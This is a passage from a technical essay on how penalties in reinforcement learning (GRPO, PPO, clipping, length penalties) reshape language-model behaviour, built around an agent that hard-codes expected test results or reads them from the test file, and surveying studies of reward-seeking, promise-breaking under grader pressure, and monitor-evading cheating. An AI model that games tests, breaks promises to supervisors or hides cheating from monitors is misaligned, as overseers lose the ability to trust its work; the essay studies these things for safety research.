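This drift stops if the check also catches the variant, because the check then penalises the variant more often as the agent uses it more. The average gradient from earlier, p(k) × (Q(k) − V), already includes this effect. If both bad plans score −1 and the honest one scores 0, the average gradients on the logits of the first bad plan, the variant and the honest plan are −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09. If the check misses the variant, they are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06.

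Repeating small average updates until the agent hard-codes in only 10% of runs gives these results, assuming as before that each option has its own logits:

| Plan | Before | Check misses the variant | Check catches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-code the results | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Read them from the test file | 30% | 80% | 8% |
| Work out the conversion | 10% | 10% | 82% |

If the check misses the variant, the penalty does not make the honest plan more likely relative to it. The variant starts out three times as likely as the honest plan, so it gets three times the upward push, and the gap widens with every update. A larger penalty would only widen the gap faster. Whether the penalty helps the honest plan depends on whether the check covers the options the model would try next.

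### Clipping under a negative advantage

The push on a token is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a reward weakens as it raises p and a penalty strengthens as it lowers p. A penalty's push grows from 0.4 when p is 0.6 to 0.9 when p is 0.1. This is harmless with fresh responses, because the model rarely picks the token once p is low. But when the trainer takes many steps on the same batch, the penalised token stays in the data and the push keeps growing.

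Clipping limits this. When the advantage A is negative, the clipped term in PPO and GRPO simplifies to:

A × max(ρ, 1 − ε)

This stops the penalty on a token from lowering its probability further once it passes the lower limit described earlier. With ε at 0.2, if a token had a probability of 0.6 when the model wrote the response, that batch stops pushing the probability down once it falls below 0.48. The next batch's limit is set from the new probability, so ten batches could still lower it to about 0.06.

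No such limit applies when a penalised token has become more likely since the model wrote the response, perhaps because other responses containing the same word earned a reward. In that case, ρ multiplies the penalty in full, so a token whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.05 gets five times the usual penalty. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, point out that the update has no upper bound only when the advantage is negative and the token has become more likely. PPO also lacks this bound, but they argue that this does more damage in GRPO, where useful tokens often get a negative advantage just for being in a failed response.

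An older fix, dual-clip PPO, cuts off the penalty once ρ reaches a limit, usually 3. Liu and Chen's version lowers the limit to 1.2 and adds a matching one for rewards. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it averaged 38.3 over three maths competitions, compared with 34.5 for GRPO and 36.5 for DAPO. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 53.3% to 49.7% with GRPO, but rose to 55.3% with either the new limits or DAPO.

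With this fix, a token whose ratio passes the limit gets no gradient, so a plan that has just become 20% more likely goes unpenalized for the rest of that batch. CISPO avoids this by capping the ratio but keeping the gradient.

### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how far penalties can go without any rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems with eight responses per problem. One version learned only from right answers and another only from wrong ones. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256:

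| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with rewards cut to a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

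Training with penalties alone nearly matched GRPO's accuracy and kept the model's answers varied. Entropy stayed close to its starting level, whereas it dropped quickly when the model trained only on right answers. The AIME differences in the last column amount to only a few problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points, but the MATH results show the same pattern. With Qwen3-4B, training on wrong answers matched GRPO on MATH (94.0 against GRPO's 93.9 with one attempt per problem), while training on right answers didn't improve the model.

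Zhu and colleagues explain this through the redistribution described above. The penalty moves probability to other tokens that were already fairly likely, barely changes tokens the model was almost certain to produce, and stops once the model stops making mistakes. Their derivation differentiates a token's probability rather than its logarithm, which multiplies the gradient by that probability and makes penalties on rare tokens look much weaker than they are in the standard update.

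That can't be the full explanation, though. The paper's two objectives are to raise the probability of right answers and to lower the probability of wrong ones. These probabilities add up to 1, so both objectives have exactly the same gradient, and the two versions differ only in their baseline. The different results must come from the ways real training departs from the exact gradient, such as using a limited number of samples and, in this case, taking four steps per batch.

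Noise probably plays a large part, because rewards amplify it and penalties correct it. Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem and uses each half the time. If both are correct and the one it uses earns a reward of 1, a step of size 1 raises that approach's probability to 73%. The model then uses it more often, earns more rewards for it and may end up with only one solution. If both are wrong, a penalty of 1 lowers the probability of the one it used to 27%, so the other is more likely to be penalized next. Training only on right answers also keeps updating the model on problems it always solves, while training only on wrong answers does not.

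Zhu and colleagues recommend their reweighted version for models with strong prior knowledge, such as Qwen. In maths, such a model's next most likely answer is often right. But if an agent habitually special-cases tests, its next most likely plan could be another way to special-case them.

Wang and colleagues examined whether penalties still steer a model when training also includes rewards. They generated responses with the finished model, then measured whether the penalty part of the update at earlier checkpoints moved the model towards or away from those responses. Their measure, the inner product of two gradients, closely tracked the actual effect of a single step. When training used only penalties, the penalties consistently moved the model towards its final behaviour. In PPO and GRPO, they mostly worked against the rewards and had no stable direction of their own. This suggests that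 in ordinary training the rewarded responses largely determine where the model's probability shifts, while the penalties keep the model from settling too early.

### Equal totals of reward and penalty

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so the rewards and penalties have equal totals. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, work out what this does to responses that the model didn't sample. They treat each complete response b as one option with probability p(b). If C is the sum of the group's advantages, the logit of b changes in proportion to:

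(b's own advantage, if the group contains b) − C × p(b)

When C is zero, the logit of any response outside the group does not change. Suppose two of four runs hard-code the results and score −1, while the other two read the results from the test file, escape the check and score 0. The advantages are −1 and +1, so the second plan's logit rises by as much as the first plan's falls. The logit of the honest plan, which none of the runs used, stays the same, whereas the two penalties without a baseline would have raised it slightly.

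This is exact only for whole responses. When only some of the responses reach a position, their advantages may not cancel, and if they don't, the other tokens at that position do get a push.

Yu and colleagues changed the balance between positive and negative advantages by scaling only the positive ones. Dividing them by ten raised the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts on all three maths benchmarks, and the gain over GRPO grew with the number of attempts. Entropy also kept rising, but late in training there was a sudden increase in the number of problems for which every answer in the group was wrong. The paper attributes this to confident wrong answers displacing right ones. Multiplying the positive advantages by ten made entropy collapse.

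Dividing the rewards by ten also changes how much each problem counts relative to the others. For a single problem, the average update keeps the same direction whatever the balance between rewards and penalties, but its size changes. By the paper's formulas, in large groups, the division shrinks the average update by 79% for a problem that the model solves one time in eight, but by only 11% for one that it solves seven times in eight. The experiment therefore tested a shift towards easier problems along with a shift towards penalties.

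The paper's final method, A-GRAE, weakens rewards while the model's success rate is low and restores them as the rate rises. It also shifts the focus from easy to hard problems over time. Compared with plain GRPO, it raised accuracy on MATH from 76.5% to 78.3%. On AIME 2025, it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 46.7% to 56.7%, a difference of three problems.

### When penalties make right answers less likely

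Right and wrong answers to the same question often share most of their reasoning, so penalizing a wrong answer can also make the right ones less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question, they sampled eight responses, made a single GRPO update, recorded how the log-probability of the right answers changed, and reset the model before the next question.

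For some questions, training barely raised the probability of the right answers, or even lowered it. When the update left out the penalties, the probability rose much more for most of these questions. The worst cases were questions where the wrong responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. According to the paper's analysis, penalising a token lowers the probability of a right answer more when the model's internal state and prediction errors at that token are similar to those along the right answer.

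Removing all penalties lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model's average score from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng and colleagues instead weaken the penalty only on the tokens where it does the most harm to right answers by this measure. In a question about odd primes, these included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to correct steps. This raised the average to 41.9. HICRA similarly tries to spare useful tokens by softening penalties on planning phrases, but it does so whether or not the phrase was part of a correct step.

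The gains are less well supported than the diagnosis. A 3-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 33.9 to 36.3, mainly because it solved five more of the 40 problems from one competition. Its scores on two larger benchmarks fell.

The effect can be much worse in agents. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied small models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong runs began with a search that returned the same documents as a right run, but those searches still got the full penalty. The probability of the agents' first searches fell faster and faster until, within 300 steps, all four models produced random tokens and training collapsed.

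Based on the averages worked out earlier, a good first search should still gain probability overall. Its probability fell instead, which suggests that shared parameters matter here, along with the noise and the training steps on old data.

To prevent the collapse, Deng and colleagues add a penalty whenever an update lowers the probability of an action in a response with a zero or positive advantage. A weak penalty only delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, but a stronger one prevented it. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 33.6% with GRPO to 44.1% with the penalty for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 35.0% to 48.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The GRPO figures come from an earlier paper's best checkpoints before collapse, and the setups differed slightly.

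### Penalising only from the first mistake

Failed responses often contain correct work. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong responses to maths problems and found at least one correct step before the first mistake in 88% of them. On average, this correct opening made up 34% of the steps.

They also tested whether these openings are useful. On eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but reached the right answer when it continued from one of its own correct openings. This comparison favours the openings because continuing 32 times from each of up to 32 openings gives the model as many as 1,024 extra attempts.

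Other evidence supports this. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter base model on 19,000 wrong responses from a stronger reasoning model. The base model still improved greatly, ending 5–10% behind a copy trained on the same number of correct responses.

Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, uses a process reward model only to find the first mistake, which is the first step that scores below 0.8. A right response is worth 1 at every token. In a wrong response, the correct opening is worth 0.5 and everything after it 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average. If the correct opening makes up 34% of each wrong response, a group of four gets these advantages:

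| Right responses in the group | Right response | Correct opening of a wrong one | From the first mistake on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +0.33 | −0.17 |
| One | +0.62 | +0.12 | −0.38 |
| Three | +0.21 | −0.29 | −0.79 |

The first row shows an improvement over GRPO, which provides no training signal when every response in a group fails. The last row shows that the opening can still get a penalty when most of the group succeeds. For models that already reason well, Liu and colleagues set that negative value to zero.

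Rewarding the whole opening taught the model to divide its work into many tiny numbered steps, so that more of its text came before the first mistake. Leaving the last part of the opening unrewarded largely stopped this. With that change, VPPO averaged 35.4, 38.0 and 44.8 on three models, compared with 33.7, 36.6 and 42.9 for GRPO, and each training step took about 10% longer.

The penalty on a bad plan depends on where the scorer places the first mistake. "The quickest route is to match the expected outputs" contains no false statement, so a model trained to find errors in maths might flag only the edit. The plan would then be worth 0.5 in penalised runs instead of 0. In the earlier example where the agent picks each plan half the time, this halves the average push against plan A, from −0.175 to −0.0875. If the scorer flags the plan itself, the push stays at −0.175, and the harmless text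 before the plan gets a much smaller penalty or none.

### Penalising drift away from a right answer

Reasoning models sometimes reach the right answer, then continue reasoning and switch to a wrong one. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses these cases to choose where in a response to apply penalties, without a separate scoring model. Its method, DASH, finds every point where the model states an answer, such as "the answer is 12", and compares that answer with the correct one.

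Text leading to a right answer gets a positive advantage, and text leading to a wrong answer gets a negative one. The positive advantage shrinks if the model only confirms the same answer again. Text before the first answer gets a small positive advantage if the response later drifts from right to wrong, and no update if the response never reaches the right answer. Responses that drift also get a partial reward, which is smaller the longer the model continues after leaving the right answer.

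These are the averages over four maths benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 57.0 |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5 |

The gain over GRPO was larger for two other models, at 1.5 and 4.1 points. The results on AIME 2025 are weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text reports an improvement of 4.7 points over the starting model, but the results table shows 1.1 with GRPO and 1.4 with Dr. GRPO. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO lowered the score from 50.3 to 47.5.

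DASH changed how the model reasons. Phrases that abandon an approach, such as "let me try another way", were 41% less common with DASH than with Dr. GRPO, although responses were about equally long. Such phrases resemble the planning phrases that HICRA is meant to protect. In Lee and colleagues' data, they were about four times as common in wrong responses as in right ones, but hard problems may cause both the changes of approach and the wrong answers.

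VPPO needs a model that can recognise a mistake, while DASH needs intermediate answers that someone can check. The calendar agent gives only one answer, at the end, so in a failed run DASH would start the penalty at that answer and leave the earlier plan out of the update.

### Length penalties

A length penalty is the simplest case in which every reasoning token counts against the model. At 0.0001 per token, the penalty for a 4,000-token response is 0.4. If the trainer assigns each token the penalty for itself and all later tokens, the first token receives the full 0.4 and one near the end receives almost none. Assigning the full 0.4 to every token gives the same average update with more noise. With either method, the tokens that set out a plan are penalized for the length of everything the plan leads to.

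A length penalty can favour the wrong plan. Suppose working out the calendar conversion takes 4,000 tokens and scores 0.8 on average, while special-casing takes 1,000 tokens and scores 0.6 because it sometimes fails the check. A penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens lowers these averages to 0.4 and 0.5, so training makes special-casing more common. Any penalty above about 0.07 per thousand tokens has this effect.

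Lee and colleagues tested mild length pressure, giving right answers a bonus that shrinks with their length. The shortest right answer in a group gets 0.2, and one four times as long gets 0.05. The average score was 56.9, about the same as with plain GRPO, but accuracy rose from 53.3 to 56.6 on MinervaMath and fell from 61.8 to 58.5 on AIME 2024, below the 60.5 the model scored before training. Entropy also collapsed, and on the AIME problems the model recovered less often from a wrong intermediate answer.

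A length penalty on the right parts of a response worked better. DASH with GRPO increases the penalty as the model continues towards a wrong answer, up to three times its initial size. Removing this increase lowered the average from 57.5 to 55.3. Both results come from one small model, and the bonus was tested at only one setting, so they don't show how strong a penalty or bonus can be before it reduces accuracy.

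## Checking whether a penalty reached the plan

Suppose training has reduced the calendar agent's special-casing to 10% of its runs. That figure would be the same whether the agent gave up the plan or still adopts it and then does something else. Telling these apart requires further checks, listed here roughly in order of effort.

### Comparing the two models position by position

The cheapest check needs no new responses. A researcher takes an existing response, runs the models from before and after training on the same text, and compares the probabilities they give to the next token at every position. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, did this for models trained on maths problems. It measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two models' probabilities and M is the average of P and Q, then:

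JS = ½ Σ P(v) × log(P(v)/M(v)) + ½ Σ Q(v) × log(Q(v)/M(v))

The result is 0 when the models agree completely and 0.693 when they have no candidate tokens in common.

The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and two models trained from it, one with DAPO and one with a GRPO recipe called SimpleRL. On the trained models' responses to AIME 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. The DAPO model probably changed more because DAPO raises the clipping limit and has no KL term.

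On average, the changes were largest at the start of a response, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end. *Sparse but Critical* links the early changes to the choice of approach and the late ones to formatting and deciding when to stop. Individual responses varied a lot, though, and large changes could appear anywhere. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, throughout the response, so changing only a few positions isn't a general feature of fine-tuning.

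The study also found that training changes some tokens the model is confident about, as well as ones it is unsure about. Most unchanged positions were ones where the model was confident, but under DAPO, the positions with a divergence above 0.1 included both confident and uncertain ones. SimpleRL's changes were more concentrated where the base model was uncertain. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the higher of two clipping limits produced a larger share of changes at confident positions.

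This is compatible with the earlier finding that about 87% of the most uncertain positions were already among the most uncertain in the base model. That figure measures where the model is uncertain, and a model can switch from one confident choice to another. So training can change a choice the model strongly favoured. However, the study trained models to get maths answers right and didn't test a penalty for misconduct.

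For a penalty, the best texts to compare are the special-casing runs that the original model wrote. An agent that has given up plan A rarely writes it, so its own responses contain little evidence about what it would do next. The two agents from the earlier calculation, which both ended up special-casing in about 10% of runs, would give these divergences:

| | Agent that began with plan A in 50% of runs | Agent that began with plan A in 99% of runs |
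|---|---|---|
| At the choice of plan | 0.10 | Below 0.001 |
| At the edit, after plan A | 0.02 | 0.28 |

In a real comparison, a large divergence at the plan means that those words have become less likely, but the agent may now express the same plan in other words. The original model's other candidates are a good place to look for the replacement. At the changed positions, more than 80% of the DAPO model's first choices were already among the base model's top three, as were more than 90% of the SimpleRL model's.

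*Sparse but Critical* leaves out each model's least likely tokens, because the models couldn't have picked them under its sampling settings. It found similar sparsity when it estimated the full probabilities. But leaving out unlikely tokens could hide a dangerous plan with a probability of 1%, so a safety check should use the full probabilities.

### Swapping tokens between the models

A change in a token's probability doesn't necessarily affect the outcome. To find out which changes did, the Qwen team had one model write the response but took the next token from the other wherever the two models' predictions diverged by more than a set threshold. They could also limit the number of swaps and let the first model finish alone.

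In this table, each accuracy is the average over 32 attempts per problem, and the counts leave out swaps that produced the same token:

| Test and training method | Trained model's tokens added to the base model's response | Accuracy | Base model's tokens added to the trained model's response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% → 25% | 29 (5%) | 26% → 8% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% → 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 45% → 8% |
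| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5% → 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 13% → 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → 4% |

Swapping between 1.5% and 10% of the tokens was therefore enough to restore or erase the whole gain. It is surprising that so few swaps were needed, though we would expect enough of them to recover the second model's accuracy, since with a threshold of zero the mixture would be the second model.

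Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, so the gain didn't depend on one decisive token. The first few swaps had a measurable effect, even though the other model then wrote the rest. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. Reading tokens may therefore be an unreliable way to sort them into plan and filler, since a word that looks harmless may still change what the model writes later.

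The same technique could show where a penalty acted. Someone would let the penalised agent write the run but restore the original model's probabilities at either the plan or the edit. With the made-up numbers from before, special-casing would return to these levels:

| Restored from the original model | Agent that began at 50% | Agent that began at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| The choice of plan | 33% | 10% |
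| The choice to make the edit | 17% | 79% |
| Both | 45% | 79% |

In the second agent, the penalty never changed the choice of plan, so restoring the old choice makes no difference, while restoring the edit brings back the entire habit. Real plans span many tokens, so the experimenter would have to decide where the choice of plan begins and ends, and that decision could change the result.

### Forcing the plan and blocking the act

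One could use these methods to test the calendar agent more directly. The proposed test has three steps, each of which would be run on both the original and the penalised models.

The experimenter first lets the agent work freely and counts how often it adopts the special-casing plan. A person or a judge model has to read the runs and look for the plan in any wording. If the original model adopts it in 20% of 200 runs and the penalised model in 10% of another 200, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points.

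Next, the experimenter copies the opening of an old special-casing run, up to the end of the plan, into the agent's response and lets the agent continue. In the earlier example, where special-casing fell from 18% of runs to 9%, the edit will still follow the forced plan 90% of the time if the agent now writes that plan half as often, but only 45% of the time if it writes the plan as often as before. Forcing an honest plan as well would show whether inserting text disturbs the agent regardless of what the text says.

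Finally, the experimenter forces the plan again, but the environment blocks the edit that returns the six expected results. The agent may then work out the conversion, or it may try a variant such as reading the results from the test file. Gui found that when one route was closed, models looked for a forbidden fix elsewhere. The comparison with the original model is therefore important here, because the original may search for variants just as often as the trained model.

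| Plan chosen freely | Edit after the forced plan | When the edit is blocked | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less often | As often as before | A variant | The penalty changed the choice of plan, but an agent that adopts the plan still pursues it |
| Less often | Less often | Honest work | The penalty changed both |
| As often as before | Less often | Honest work | The agent still writes the plan but no longer carries it out |
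| As often as before | Less often | A variant | The agent has kept its aim and avoids only the penalised route |
| As often as before | As often as before | Either | The penalty changed neither |

The forced plan is the weakest part of the test, because an agent may treat words it would no longer have chosen as a mistake and correct them. That correction is weak evidence of what the agent does when it reaches the same plan by itself. The block covers only variants that the environment allows and the experimenter thinks to look for. Honest work in one repository also doesn't rule out special-casing in another.

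### What the model is pursuing

A model may still act on a plan that doesn't appear in its text. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed a model's beliefs and watched its behaviour to test whether it does what its users and developers want or what it thinks its grader rewards. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

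Their method fine-tunes a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language), while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model gets documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is:

gap = (share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when users prefer them)

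A positive gap means the model's behavior follows the grader's preferences. The documents describe what each party prefers but never how AI models behave, so they contain no AI behavior for the model to imitate.

The two parties' preferences have to conflict because models otherwise assume that one party shares the other's. In early tests that stated only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and started using them, so its behaviour couldn't be used to tell whom it was trying to please.

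To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the party it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model also favoured the grader.

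They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a test with a promise, but results were mixed on two other evaluations.

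The promise test is the closest to the calendar example. The agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
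| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the agent could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The documents also made honesty more prominent, which may be why both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level. The difference between the rates under the two sets is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

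Models that cheat on tests also seem more likely to follow the grader. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that penalising misbehaviour during training may therefore change only what a model believes its grader rewards, not its underlying preferences. In that case, the calendar agent would stop special-casing because it had learned that a check exists.

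Their method could test for this. One copy of the penalised agent would learn that the grader no longer penalises special-casing but users still object to it. Another copy would learn that the grader still penalises it but users no longer object. If special-casing returned mainly in the first copy, the agent's good behaviour depended on the grader's penalty. The o3 experiments compared stages of a whole training run and didn't isolate the effect of a penalty, so they don't show how often penalties produce this kind of dependence.

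The method's results also apply only to the kinds of task tested, most of which involved coding. In some of these tasks, the models rarely recalled the invented facts. The documents could also favour one party for reasons nobody noticed. A positive gap doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its parameters.

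The o3 result may also be specific to certain models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's project during a course, on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to generalise from it.

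### How unscored traits spread

An aim that the scorer never reads can still become more or less common if it tends to accompany high or low scores. Evolutionary biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. Give every possible response a trait value s, for example 1 if it adopts plan A and 0 if it doesn't. Let r be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of s under the new model equals the average of r × s under the old one, and r itself averages 1, so:

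change in the average of s = the covariance of r and s under the old model

If the update makes penalised responses less likely, and most of them contain plan A, then r is low where s is 1. The covariance is therefore negative and plan A becomes rarer, even though nobody scored the plan itself. If every response contains plan A, the covariance is zero because s never varies, and the plan stays as common as before. The average update gave the same result for entrenched plans.

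*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions for each prompt and learns with GRPO. The reward depends on the action's quality. Each action also has a trait that doesn't affect the reward, but the researchers made it correlate with quality to different degrees. Traits became more common during training when they correlated positively with reward and rarer when they correlated negatively.

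The equation is exact, but it needs the new probabilities, so by itself it only describes a change after the fact. Predicting a change requires a further assumption about how scores change probabilities. Whoever uses the equation also has to define the trait. Two traits that appear in exactly the same training runs, such as "wants to pass the tests" and "writes the phrase about expected outputs", have the same covariance, so the equation doesn't show which of them will appear in a new task.

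*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research and elsewhere, is a larger effort to measure these pressures. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the change in a trait's frequency down into the separate training pressures behind it, so that researchers can quantify arguments about reward-seeking that have so far been mostly verbal. They tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups.

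The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments. For example, it favours finding out what the grader rewards, which helps everywhere, over a trick that helps in only one calendar repository. *Physics of RL* had proposed the same with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still take over if the training is diverse enough.

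If varied training makes a model pay more attention to the grader, a penalty in one environment may teach it one more thing that graders check. This is an inference from the prediction, and neither work tests it on a penalty for a bad plan.

### Two readings of what a penalty changes

On one reading, the update weakens whatever produced the act. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, argues for describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions and gain or lose influence through selection. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, similarly holds that a well-rewarded behaviour strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of the model's other motives. By the same logic, a penalty for special-casing should weaken the wish to pass the tests by any means, along with the other behaviour that comes from that wish.

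Some evidence suggests that training can change something this general. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, improved models' behaviour outside the training domains, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But that training rewarded good conduct, whereas a penalty may only move probability to a close variant of the bad plan.

A penalty may instead remove only the particular way of cheating that the model sampled. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. A monitor that works well early in training may miss most of the cheating later.

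*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a reason that fits both readings. Training may reinforce the high-level features behind an output as well as the output itself, but the reward only evaluates the behaviour and motives the model tries out. If the calendar agent never does honest work in training, the reward cannot strengthen the motive for it.

Højmark and colleagues give another reason to expect a penalty to have narrow effects on models that think about their graders. They cite earlier work on training against scheming, in which the improvement carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. A model that is aware of its graders can attribute the penalty to them without changing its aim.

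Even people who think training acts on motives doubt anyone can predict which motive it will change. Puria's example is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits the cheating. The developers hope the model will connect cheating with following instructions rather than become more inclined to seek reward. But the training might strengthen reward-seeking anyway and tie it to features of the environments where those prompts appear, and the score would be the same in both cases.

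The arithmetic of the update suggests that each reading is right under different conditions. A penalty can weaken the cause of an act when some sampled runs lack that cause and score better. If the honest plan and the special-casing plan both appear often, and the check catches every form of special-casing, the update weakens the aim of special-casing. If all the runs share that aim and differ only in the route they take, the update favors some routes over others. In either case, the effect can spread further through shared parameters, by an amount that can't be calculated from this arithmetic.

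Hu and Ward's alternative to penalties, GRAFT, lets the model learn from the cheating that a monitor detects, but confines those updates to a separate set of parameters and deletes that set after training. In their experiments, the deletion could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed. This suggests that detected and undetected cheating relied on some of the same parameters, which is consistent with the first reading. A penalty might also act on shared parameters, but the undetected cheating would keep earning rewards that reverse the penalty's effect. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, so it is unclear whether cheating in larger models is as easy to separate from the rest of what they learn.
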